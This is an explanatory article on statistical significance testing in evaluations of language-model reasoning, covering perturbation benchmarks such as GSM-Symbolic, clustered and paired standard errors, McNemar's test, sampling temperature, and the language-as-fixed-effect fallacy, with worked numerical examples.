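# Statistical significance testing in evaluations of language-model reasoning

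## Perturbation benchmarks and what a significance test asks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a language model's score on it is usually the percentage it gets right. A perturbation benchmark changes the names, numbers or wording of each question in an existing benchmark in a way meant to preserve the logic. A model that works out the answers should do about as well when apples become pears and 12 becomes 15, but one that is partly repeating problems from its training data may do worse. The perturbation effect is the change in the model's chance of answering correctly, and researchers often treat a large effect as evidence about how the model reasons.

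Researchers use significance tests to check whether there is an effect before interpreting it. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) gave Meta-Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, 100 grade-school maths problems and 5,000 altered versions of them. It got 55.0 percent of the originals right and 47.4 percent of the altered versions. That fall of 7.56 percentage points is equivalent to seven or eight questions on a test of 100. Some of it could be luck, since those particular questions, or the particular numbers in them, may have happened to suit the model.

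### GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic

The original problems come from GSM8K ("Grade School Math 8K"), which OpenAI released in 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) describes about 8,500 problems written by people, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. One example in the paper asks how many sodas are left after Tina buys three 12-packs for a party of six, where three people drink three sodas each, two drink four each and one drinks five. The paper gives the answer as 11, but the correct answer is 14, because the worked solution adds an extra 3 to the number of sodas drunk. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them.

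These problems were hard for the models of the time. Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80 percent through fine-tuning (further training on the GSM8K problems), about 57,000 times as many as the largest model they tried. Three years later GPT-4o scored 95 percent. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) counts GSM8K among the benchmarks the field regards as saturated, meaning that scores are so high that people attribute the remaining mistakes to label noise (errors in the answer key).

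A model may score high on a well-known public test because some of the questions were in its training data, a problem called data contamination. This concern was one of the reasons for GSM-Symbolic, a perturbation benchmark from Apple presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) picked 100 GSM8K test questions at random and turned each into a template by replacing the names and numbers with variables. Annotators set a range of values for each variable and added conditions to keep the problem sensible, such as divisibility to ensure a whole-number answer. Automatic checks confirmed that no original value remained in the template and that putting the original values back reproduced the original answer. The team also read ten generated samples per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

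They drew 50 variants from each template, for a total of 5,000 questions, and arranged these into 50 parallel test sets of 100. Each set had one variant of every original question. They tested 25 models, of which 21 were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four were from OpenAI. Every prompt began with eight solved examples, and the models wrote out their steps before the final answer.

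Scores varied from set to set. Google's Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, although the sets differ only in names and values. Most models also did worse on the variants than on the originals. Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0 percent to an average of 79.1 and Microsoft's Phi-2 from 53.0 to 41.4, while GPT-4o hardly changed (95.0 to 94.9). Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues also noted that the original score was often more than one standard deviation from the centre of the variant scores, which is a looser criterion than the usual significance tests use. The standard deviation here is the typical distance of the 50 scores from their average. By their count, the original score was above the centre for 21 of the 25 models, and they suggested contamination as one explanation.

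Oddly, the same paper reports a higher score for Meta-Llama-3-8B on the variants (74.6 percent) than on the originals (61.0 percent), and it gives the same 74.6 for the instruction-tuned version of the model. The figures of 55.0 and 47.4 come from the re-run by Długosz and colleagues.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made harder versions of the benchmark by adding one or two clauses to each problem. The instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 79.1 percent to 68.1 percent with one added clause and 41.8 percent with two. In the NoOp version, they added a clause that had no bearing on the answer, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 points. For example, they added to one problem that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average, and many models subtracted the five.

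They hypothesized from these results that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, where "novel" is meant to exclude memorized solutions.

Other researchers have continued to build on the 100 templates. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expands the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests by adding paraphrases, typing errors, padding, conflicting instructions and other changes, each at increasing levels. A model "collapses" at the first level where its accuracy drops below 80 percent of its own baseline. All four models in the study collapsed under conflicting instructions. The 80 percent threshold doesn't depend on the number of questions, so the definition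 doesn't account for chance variation in accuracy.

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the templates in 15 languages. Across 705 model-language pairs, accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the variants than on the originals. In English the gap was only 1.7 points, and its uncertainty range includes zero.

### The vocabulary of a significance test

Someone tosses a coin ten times, gets nine heads, and wants to know whether the coin is biased. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that the chance of heads is 0.5. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences, and 22 of them contain at least nine heads or at least nine tails, so the p-value is 22/1,024, or about 0.021.

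The null hypothesis for a perturbation benchmark is that the perturbation effect is zero, meaning the model is equally likely to answer the original questions and their variants correctly. Długosz and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.026 for Meta-Llama-3-8B. If altering the questions made no difference to this model's chance of a correct answer, a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, would occur about 26 times in 1,000.

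Researchers compare a p-value with a significance threshold, nearly always 0.05, and call the result statistically significant if the p-value is below it. No mathematical result makes 0.05 the right threshold. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, introduces the American Statistical Association's position with a complaint from the statistician George Cobb. He said that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and that scientists use it because they learned it in college.

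A significance test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result where there is no effect. With a threshold of 0.05, testing 20 unaffected models produces about one false positive on average. Długosz and colleagues tested 20 models, and correcting for that number raises the p-value for Meta-Llama-3-8B from 0.026 to 0.432. A false negative is a real effect that the test misses.

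Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Suppose we test whether a coin is fair, and it really lands heads 70 percent of the time. With ten tosses and the 0.05 threshold, the result is significant only if at least nine tosses land on the same side, which happens about 15 percent of the time with this coin. The power is therefore about 15 percent, and the other 85 percent of such experiments end in a false negative. With 100 tosses, the power is about 98 percent. So "not significant" can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one, and we can't tell which from the p-value alone.

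*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to common misinterpretations of p-values. Two matter especially here: treating a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true, and treating it as a measure of effect size. Both contradict principles in the association's statement, which Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists. A p-value of 0.026 does not mean there is a 2.6 percent chance that Meta-Llama-3-8B has no perturbation effect. And a very small p-value can accompany a small effect. A coin that lands heads 5,200 times in 10,000 tosses has a p-value below 0.0001, but 52 percent heads is close enough to fair for most purposes.

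Judging the size of a difference requires an estimate with a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95 percent. The English gap of 1.7 points in Enevoldsen and colleagues has a 95 percent interval from −0.6 to 4.0, so the data fit a fall of four points about as well as a slight rise. The estimated gap for Russian is 5.5 points, with an interval from 4.6 to 6.5, well above zero.

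Percentage points are an awkward unit here because a five-point fall from 95 percent doubles the number of mistakes, while a five-point fall from 50 percent increases it by a tenth. Statisticians therefore tend to use odds, the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. For Meta-Llama-3-8B, the odds are 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 on the originals and 0.474/0.526 = 0.90 on the variants. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.74, where 1 would mean no difference. Halving the odds lowers a score of 50 percent to 33 percent, but a score of 95 percent only to 90.5 percent. No change in odds can push a score above 100 percent or below zero.

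The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are zero at 50 percent, and here they are 0.20 for the originals and −0.10 for the variants. Effects on this scale add instead of multiplying, which is convenient for regression. Enevoldsen and colleagues report that variants carry a penalty of 0.30 in log-odds, which means the odds are multiplied by 0.74.

Długosz and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.49 for Meta-Llama-3-8B, with a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.91, while calculating it directly from the two percentages gives 0.74. Both are correct. Their statistical model allows each question its own difficulty and estimates the effect for a given question, whereas pooling easy and hard questions into one percentage pulls the ratio towards 1.

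### Chance, cause and reasoning

Taken alone, the fall from 55.0 to 47.4 percent passes the conventional test because the p-value is below 0.05 and the interval excludes 1. This is evidence that the difference is larger than chance would readily produce. But no p-value, however small, can establish what caused the difference or what that cause implies about reasoning. The abstract of *GSM-Symbolic* moves from a decline in accuracy to the absence of genuine logical reasoning in a few sentences.

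A drop in accuracy on the variants can have several causes. The model may have seen the original problems in training. The variants may be unintentionally harder, for instance because they contain larger numbers, as Długosz and colleagues found they do. Or an added clause may be more relevant than its writers thought. When *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the NoOp experiment on newer models with only clearly irrelevant clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points. Each of these causes would produce a real, repeatable difference, which a significance test on the accuracies alone would detect without identifying the cause.

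Telling them apart requires other evidence. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* compared scores on GSM8K with scores on GSM1k, a matched set of new problems, and found accuracy drops of up to 8 percent. It also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems tended to show bigger drops (Spearman's r² was 0.36), which suggests partial memorisation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. Many models, especially the strongest, showed minimal signs of memorisation.

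Even when the cause of a change in scores is known, drawing a conclusion about reasoning requires a premise about what reasoning is. Mirzadeh and colleagues offer one when they write that a grade-school student with genuine mathematical understanding would not vary this much when only the names change. This is plausible for names but less so for numbers, because a student can set up a problem correctly and then make an arithmetic error in a long multiplication. Długosz and colleagues argue that such errors should not count as failures of reasoning. They also leave open how far grade-school maths can stand in for reasoning.

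Memorisation seems to be the explanation that best supports the pessimistic reading, but even it supports that reading less than it appears to. Suppose Meta-Llama-3-8B had memorised 14 of the 100 originals, a mix of easy and hard ones, and solved the rest at the 47.4 percent rate it shows on the variants. It would score 14 plus 47.4 percent of 86, which is 54.8, almost exactly the 55.0 it got. It would have no perturbation effect on those other 86 questions, and the gap would not show whether it reasons through them.

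## Comparing raw accuracies

A raw accuracy comparison subtracts one percentage from another. Meta-Llama-3-8B's accuracy falls 7.56 points, from 55.0 percent on 100 original questions to 47.4 percent on 5,000 variants. A p-value calculated from only the two scores and the two question counts is about 0.13, whereas Długosz and colleagues obtained 0.026 from the same answers with a mixed model. The first calculation wrongly assumes that all 5,100 answers are independent of one another.

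### The textbook test

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between that score and the true value that arises from sampling alone. For a proportion p of right answers to n independent questions, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error on the originals is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) = 0.0497, or 5.0 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 45 to 65 percent. On the variants, the standard error is 0.7 points because n is 50 times as large.

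When two scores are independent, their squared standard errors add up, so the standard error of the difference is

√(4.97² + 0.71²) = 5.02 points

An unpaired z-test divides the difference by its standard error, which here gives z = 7.56 / 5.02 = 1.50. If the perturbation had no effect, z would follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero, and a value at least 1.50 from zero in either direction would occur 13 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the fall runs from −2.3 to 17.4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight rise to a very large drop.

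Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 originals. With five million variants instead of 5,000, the standard error of the difference would still be 5.0 points.

### Fifty versions of one question

The 0.7-point figure for the variants is calculated as if the 5,000 answers were independent, but they come from only 100 templates. A model that can't set up a problem about successive discounts will probably fail most of the problem's 50 versions, so later failures add little information beyond the first ten.

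Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one village. They measure its cost by the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error):

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of versions per template and ρ is the within-template correlation. ρ is 0 if answers to the same template are no more alike than answers to different templates, and 1 if all versions of a template get the same result. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 5,000 variants give only as much information as 5,000 / 25.5, or about 196, independent answers. The standard error of the variant score rises by a factor of √25.5, from 0.7 to 3.6 points.

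The assumed correlation of 0.5 is reasonable. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic with a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. At that correlation, 5,000 variants would give as much information as about 134 independent answers. The correlation between single answers should be somewhat lower, because Qiu averaged 16 answers to each question, which removes some of the noise.

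Qiu also drew many 100-question tests from the benchmark, varying the number of templates the questions came from, and recorded how often a naive 95 percent interval contained the model's score on the whole pool.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Naive intervals that contain the pool score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
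| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The naive intervals are about 13.5 points wide in every row because the formula depends only on the score and the number of questions. (The 99 percent in the top row is too high because 100 templates are a large share of Qiu's pool of 250.) Adjusting for the design effect brings the naive standard error close to the measured one. With ten templates, the naive standard error is about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by 2.77, the square root of the design effect, gives 9.4 points, and the measured value is 9.2.

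An analyst doesn't have to assume a value for ρ, since the answers themselves contain the information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic that adapts methods from the social sciences, recommends clustered standard errors:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers from the same cluster, where sᵢ and sⱼ are their scores and s̄ is the overall average. If answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

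Miller computed clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one (1.34 against 0.44). On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10. MGSM is the closest of the three to a template benchmark because it asks each of its 250 grade-school maths problems in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 answers give about the same precision as 700 independent ones. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow.

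### Two scores from the same templates

Clustered standard errors alone make the difference in the running example less significant. Clustering raises the standard error for the variants from 0.7 to 3.6 points, which raises the standard error of the difference from 5.0 to 6.1 points and the p-value from 0.13 to 0.22.

But this calculation still treats the originals and the variants as unrelated, even though each original shares a template with 50 of the variants. If the 100 templates happen to be hard, both scores will be low, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared difficulty. Adding the two squared standard errors counts that difficulty twice.

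The remedy is to calculate a difference for each template. This is the original's score (1 or 0) minus the share of its 50 variants that the model got right. The 100 differences average the same 7.56 points as before, and the standard error of that average is their standard deviation divided by √100. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two sets of scores come from the same questions.

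The published tables don't include results for each template, but the same assumption as before gives an idea of the answer. Suppose an original resembles its variants as closely as they resemble one another, with a correlation of 0.5, and let σ² be the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, about 0.25. The template's difficulty drops out of each difference, which leaves the noise in one answer, σ²(1 − ρ), plus the noise in an average of 50 answers, σ²(1 − ρ)/50. Over 100 templates the standard error is

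√( 0.25 × 0.5 × (1 + 1/50) / 100 ) = 0.036

or 3.6 points.

| Treatment of the 5,100 answers | Standard error of the fall | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5.0 points | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| Variants clustered by template | 6.1 points | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| Clustered, and paired with their originals | 3.6 points | 2.1 | 0.03 |

The bottom row is close to the 0.026 from the mixed model, which also accounts for the shared templates. In this design the naive test is too cautious and would miss some real effects.

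Other designs have the opposite problem, and the naive standard error is too small. Suppose a researcher compares 5,000 variants of 100 templates with 5,000 variants of 100 different templates, so the results can't be paired. The naive standard error of the difference is 1.0 point, but the true one, again with ρ = 0.5, is 5.0 points, so a five-point difference that arose by chance would look like overwhelming evidence of a real one.

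When a study compares names-only variants with numbers-only variants of the same 100 templates, using 5,000 of each, the naive standard error of 1.0 point can be too large or too small. It is too large if changing the numbers has the same effect on every template, because pairing then removes all the variation in template difficulty. If the effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of more than about 7 points, the naive standard error is too small. At a standard deviation of 20 points, the correct standard error is 2.1 points, about twice the naive value.

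In an example from Miller, two fictional models score 75.3 and 78.0 percent on MGSM. The naive standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, so the 2.7-point gap appears significant (z = 2.3). Accounting for pairing and clustering raises the standard error to 1.7 points. The interval for the difference then runs from −6.1 to +0.7, which includes zero, so the gap is not significant.

Pairing helps more when the two sets of scores are more strongly correlated. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. When the two sets of scores have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example mistakenly gives a reduction of one third at 0.5, but the paper's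 formula gives one half.) Scores on an original question and its variants should be at least as strongly correlated as two models' scores on the same question, but readers can't check this from a table of percentages.

### McNemar's test

When each original question has exactly one altered counterpart, a paired test requires only counting. Let b be the number of questions that a model answers correctly in the original form and wrongly in the altered form, and c the number for which the reverse holds. McNemar's test (1947) compares b with c and leaves out questions whose result stayed the same. If the alteration makes no difference, each changed result is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The exact p-value is therefore the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as b to c.

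For larger counts researchers often use an approximation,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Some subtract 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does. With few changed results the choice matters. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, of which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The exact p-value is 0.039, while the approximation gives 0.020 without the correction and 0.046 with it.

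The percentages alone don't determine the p-value. Suppose a model gets 55 of 100 original questions right and 47 of 100 variants, one per original, a drop of eight points. If only ten questions changed between right and wrong, with nine losses and one gain, the p-value is 0.021, the same as for nine heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. If 40 changed, with 24 losses and 16 gains, the p-value is 0.27.

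*DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of 268 questions for research agents, shows how pairing affects a significance test. Claude Opus 4.6 got 20.1 percent right and Gemini Flash 18.4 percent. McNemar's test, which is paired, gives a p-value of 0.243, while an unpaired z-test on the same percentages would give about 0.62. Neither result is significant, but the paired test is more sensitive.

A perturbation study can use McNemar's test directly. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gave five models the same 164 programming problems under 27 combinations of instructions about format, persona and urgency, and used the test to compare conditions. It also reports b/c as an odds ratio. With b and c as defined above, a ratio of 2 means that two of the model's answers change from right to wrong for every one that changes from wrong to right. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*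 (2026) did much the same with prompts in Chinese and English.

GSM-Symbolic doesn't fit this test well because each original has 50 variants. Entering all 5,000 original-variant pairs would count every original 50 times, which brings back the clustering problem. Picking one variant per original is valid but discards the other 49. With a within-template correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error is 5.0 points with one variant per original and 3.6 points with all 50, so it is better to base the test on the average within each template.

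### Asking the model again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within questions) / n

The variance between questions reflects their differing difficulty, and only adding questions reduces its contribution to the error. The variance within questions comes from randomness in the answers. Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides this within-question variance by K.

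Suppose a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6. Averaging two answers per question reduces the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled. The answers to each question have to be averaged before any standard error is computed, because they form a cluster. For multiple-choice questions without written-out reasoning, the probability that the model assigns to the correct option can serve as the score, which removes the randomness of sampling answers.

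Greedy decoding removes the randomness from a model's output by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran their models this way. In principle, every run then gives the same answer, but the score is no more precise a measure of the model's ability.

Miller uses one-word true/false questions to show why setting the temperature to zero can fail to reduce the total variance. If the chance of a right answer at normal temperature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the variance of a single answer is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness within them. At temperature zero, the model always answers a question correctly if that chance was above 50 percent and always incorrectly if it was below. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them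 rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1, it gets 67 percent right at normal temperature and 75 percent at temperature zero. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, though a researcher who wants to know how a model behaves at temperature zero should test it there.

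### When 100 questions are too few for the normal curve

The z-test and the intervals of ±1.96 standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that benchmarks often have too few questions for this approximation to be accurate.

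They tested this by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100 percent, generated 200 artificial sets of results for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions per set, and repeated this five times. Then they counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals based on the normal curve contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers, also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

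The problem is worst when accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100 percent. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927 that most statistical software includes, runs from 84 to 100 percent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this or a Bayesian interval, which assumes at first that every accuracy is equally likely and then updates that assumption with the results. For 20 out of 20, the Bayesian interval also starts at 84 percent.

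The choice between the normal and Wilson intervals hardly matters for a score of 55 out of 100, where the normal interval is 45.2 to 64.8 and the Wilson interval is 45.2 to 64.4. The difference is large enough to change some conclusions for GPT-4o's 95 out of 100 on the GSM-Symbolic originals, where the normal interval is 90.7 to 99.3 and the Wilson interval is 88.8 to 97.8.

In the simulations with clustered questions, neither the naive nor the clustered standard errors gave correct coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave correct coverage at every sample size. The results for paired comparisons were similar. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual methods work when a benchmark has thousands of independent questions. They argue for the alternatives partly because these need almost no extra computation and do no worse on large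 benchmarks.

This is a real defect, but a modest one compared with ignoring clustering. A 95 percent interval that covers the truth 92.5 percent of the time is slightly too narrow, whereas Qiu's naive intervals for tests built from ten templates covered it about half the time. The standard correction for clustering is also less reliable when there are few clusters. When Qiu computed intervals by resampling whole templates, they covered the pool score 98 percent of the time with 100 templates but only 85 percent with ten. GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates, which puts it at the safe end of that range.

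### The spread of the 50 test sets

Mirzadeh and colleagues used none of these methods to judge the fall from the original questions to the variants. They checked only whether a model's original score was more than one standard deviation from the centre of its 50 variant scores. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post that reanalyses their published figures, calls this criterion "hand-wavy". About 32 percent of draws from a normal curve would meet it. More strikingly, 21 of the 25 models had an original score above the centre. This is still much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 25 coin tosses, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions and several are versions of one another.

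The spread of the scores is also a problem. All 50 sets use the same templates, so the scores differ only because of the names and numbers. In the re-run by Długosz and colleagues, the 50 scores of Meta-Llama-3-8B have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, whereas sets of 100 unrelated questions would have given 5.0.

The blog post found the same pattern in the original data. The instruction-tuned version of this model scored between about 69 and 81 percent on the variant sets, a narrower range than the Wilson interval of roughly 65 to 82 percent around its score of 74 percent on the originals. The ICLR post attributes the narrower range to the shared templates and concludes that the variation is unsurprising.

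The narrow spread does have a use, because it reveals the within-template correlation:

ρ = 1 − (3.2 / 5.0)² ≈ 0.59

Replacing the assumed 0.5 with this value gives a standard error of 3.2 points for the paired difference and a p-value of about 0.02. So the spread is a fair basis for judging only whether the original names and numbers look like an ordinary draw from these 100 templates. A fall of 7.56 points is 2.3 times the standard error, which suggests that they don't.

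Claims about reasoning concern grade-school problems in general, but 50 sets built from the same 100 templates can't show how much the fall in accuracy would change with 100 different templates. Suppose the perturbation has a large effect on problems the model has memorised and none on the rest, so that the effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 25 points. This adds an uncertainty of 25/√100 = 2.5 points. The standard error rises from 3.2 to √(3.2² + 2.5²), or about 4.1 points, and the p-value rises to about 0.06.

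## Treating benchmark questions as a sample

A standard error describes how much a result would vary if someone repeated the study, so it depends on what the repeat would change. If someone gave Meta-Llama-3-8B the same 100 GSM8K questions again at temperature zero, it would in principle get the same 55 right, and the standard error would be zero. The textbook standard error of 5.0 points applies to a repeat with 100 different questions.

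Which repeat of the evaluation to imagine depends on the claim. A report that the model solved 55 of these 100 problems needs no error bar, but a claim that it can solve about 55 percent of grade-school maths problems does, because it also covers problems that nobody gave the model. Claims about reasoning are of this broader kind. Researchers run GSM8K, for example, to learn how well a model solves grade-school maths problems in general.

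Statisticians express the choice by treating an effect as fixed or random. A fixed effect stays the same from one study to the next, like the average effect of altering a question. A random effect, such as the difficulty of a particular question, belongs to an item the study drew from a larger set, and a repeat of the study would draw different items.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, faced this problem in the 1960s. They gave participants a list of words, and in their significance tests they treated the participants as a sample of people but the words as if there were no others. In 1973 Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. He illustrated it with a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964, which Ball, Chen and Herley retell in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024).

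Suppose people type nouns and verbs equally fast on average. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, recruits participants and finds that they type the nouns significantly faster. A second experimenter picks different words and finds that people type the verbs significantly faster. Both results would replicate with new participants and the same words, but neither generalizes to nouns and verbs as a whole.

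Suppose nouns and verbs take equally long to type on average, but typing times vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. If each experimenter randomly picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs, the difference between the two sets' average typing times has a standard deviation of 100 × √(2/20), or 32 milliseconds, from the choice of words alone. With enough participants to measure that difference with a standard error of 5 milliseconds, any gap above about 10 milliseconds is significant. About 76 percent of such experiments would then find a significant difference where none exists, half in favour of nouns and half in favour of verbs. Recruiting more participants raises this percentage, because even smaller gaps become significant. The experimenters can lower it only by using more words.

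That case is extreme but not absurd. In 1976, Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* reported simulations in which tests that allowed for variation only among participants, or only among words, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

Clark's remedy was to run two analyses and combine them. One averages over words and tests the effect across participants, which gives a statistic F₁. The other averages over participants and tests it across words, which gives F₂. With two conditions, each F is the squared ratio of the difference to its standard error. The combined statistic is

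min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

which amounts to adding the two squared standard errors before dividing. If F₁ and F₂ are both 6, each passes the usual threshold of about 4, but min F′ is 3 and doesn't.

According to *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013), the *Journal of Memory and Language* for a time made reporting min F′ a standard for publication. Many researchers thought min F′ too cautious, and the journal never required it to be significant. Forster and Dickinson had found that it was very cautious when words differed little from one another. Researchers settled for requiring F₁ and F₂ each to be significant, a rule that the pair of sixes would satisfy. Barr and colleagues found that this rule produces more false positives when an effect varies more among participants and items.

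A better solution became practical only once suitable software existed. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) showed psycholinguists how to account for variation among both participants and words in a single analysis, using a free program that Bates had developed. The analysis estimates how much participants and words vary, along with the effect of interest. In the paper's worked example, one participant is 26.2 milliseconds faster than average, and one word draws responses that are 28.3 milliseconds faster. The design is "crossed" because every participant responds to every word, whereas in nested data each pupil, say, belongs to only one school. A benchmark has the same crossed design, with models in place of participants and questions in place of words.

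Baayen and colleagues' example used response times, while benchmarks record right and wrong answers. Jaeger (2008), in *Categorical data analysis*, made the corresponding case for right-or-wrong data. Psychologists had been applying analysis of variance, a method for comparing averages, to percentages of correct answers. Jaeger showed that this can give spurious results even after the usual transformation of the percentages, and recommended mixed models that work in log-odds. A researcher whose letter appears in *A psychology researcher asks* (2011), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, described Jaeger's paper as the main reason for the field's move to such models.

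Some evaluators of language models have borrowed from this literature. *DEPART* (2026), which covers seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, cites Baayen and colleagues as the precedent for its crossed random effects.

### Counting mangoes with GPT-4

Ball and colleagues at Microsoft Research applied Clark's argument to GPT-4. They chose tasks with one correct answer and a practically unlimited supply of inputs: counting, finding the maximum or median of a list of numbers, sorting, and multiplication. They ran 500 trials in most conditions, generated a new list for each trial of the list tasks, and collected about 37,000 answers in all.

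In the counting task, GPT-4 received a list made up of two words, such as "mango" and "peach", repeated in random order, and had to count how often one of them appeared. The question came before the list in one prompt and after it in another. Ball and colleagues also replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", and in another condition raised the average share of "mango" in the list from half to 70 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

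| Length of list | Question first | List first | Question first, airedales | Question first, 70% mangoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 96.6 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 88.6 | 53.6 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 76.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 43.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 17.6 |

With lists of 20, moving the question to the end raised accuracy by 28 points. The textbook formula gives a margin of error of only ±4.4 points for the lower score. Changing the fruit to dogs and plants lowered accuracy by almost 19 points.

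Accuracy on the other tasks was just as unpredictable. When Ball and colleagues attached a person's name to each number in a list of 11, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68.4 to 89.6 percent at finding the median but fell from 94.9 to 52.0 percent at sorting. In multiplication, GPT-4 got 80.0 percent right when the four-digit number came before the two-digit one, and 69.0 percent when it came after.

In the first column, GPT-4 counts lists of 20 with 48 percent accuracy, give or take 4 points. The 500 lists are a random sample from the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible lists of mangoes and peaches, so the margin is right for other lists of the same two fruits with the same prompt. It doesn't cover other words or other prompts, and reporting the result as GPT-4's accuracy on lists of 20 in general would be a fixed-effect fallacy. Ball and colleagues conclude that the textbook margin is only a lower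 bound.

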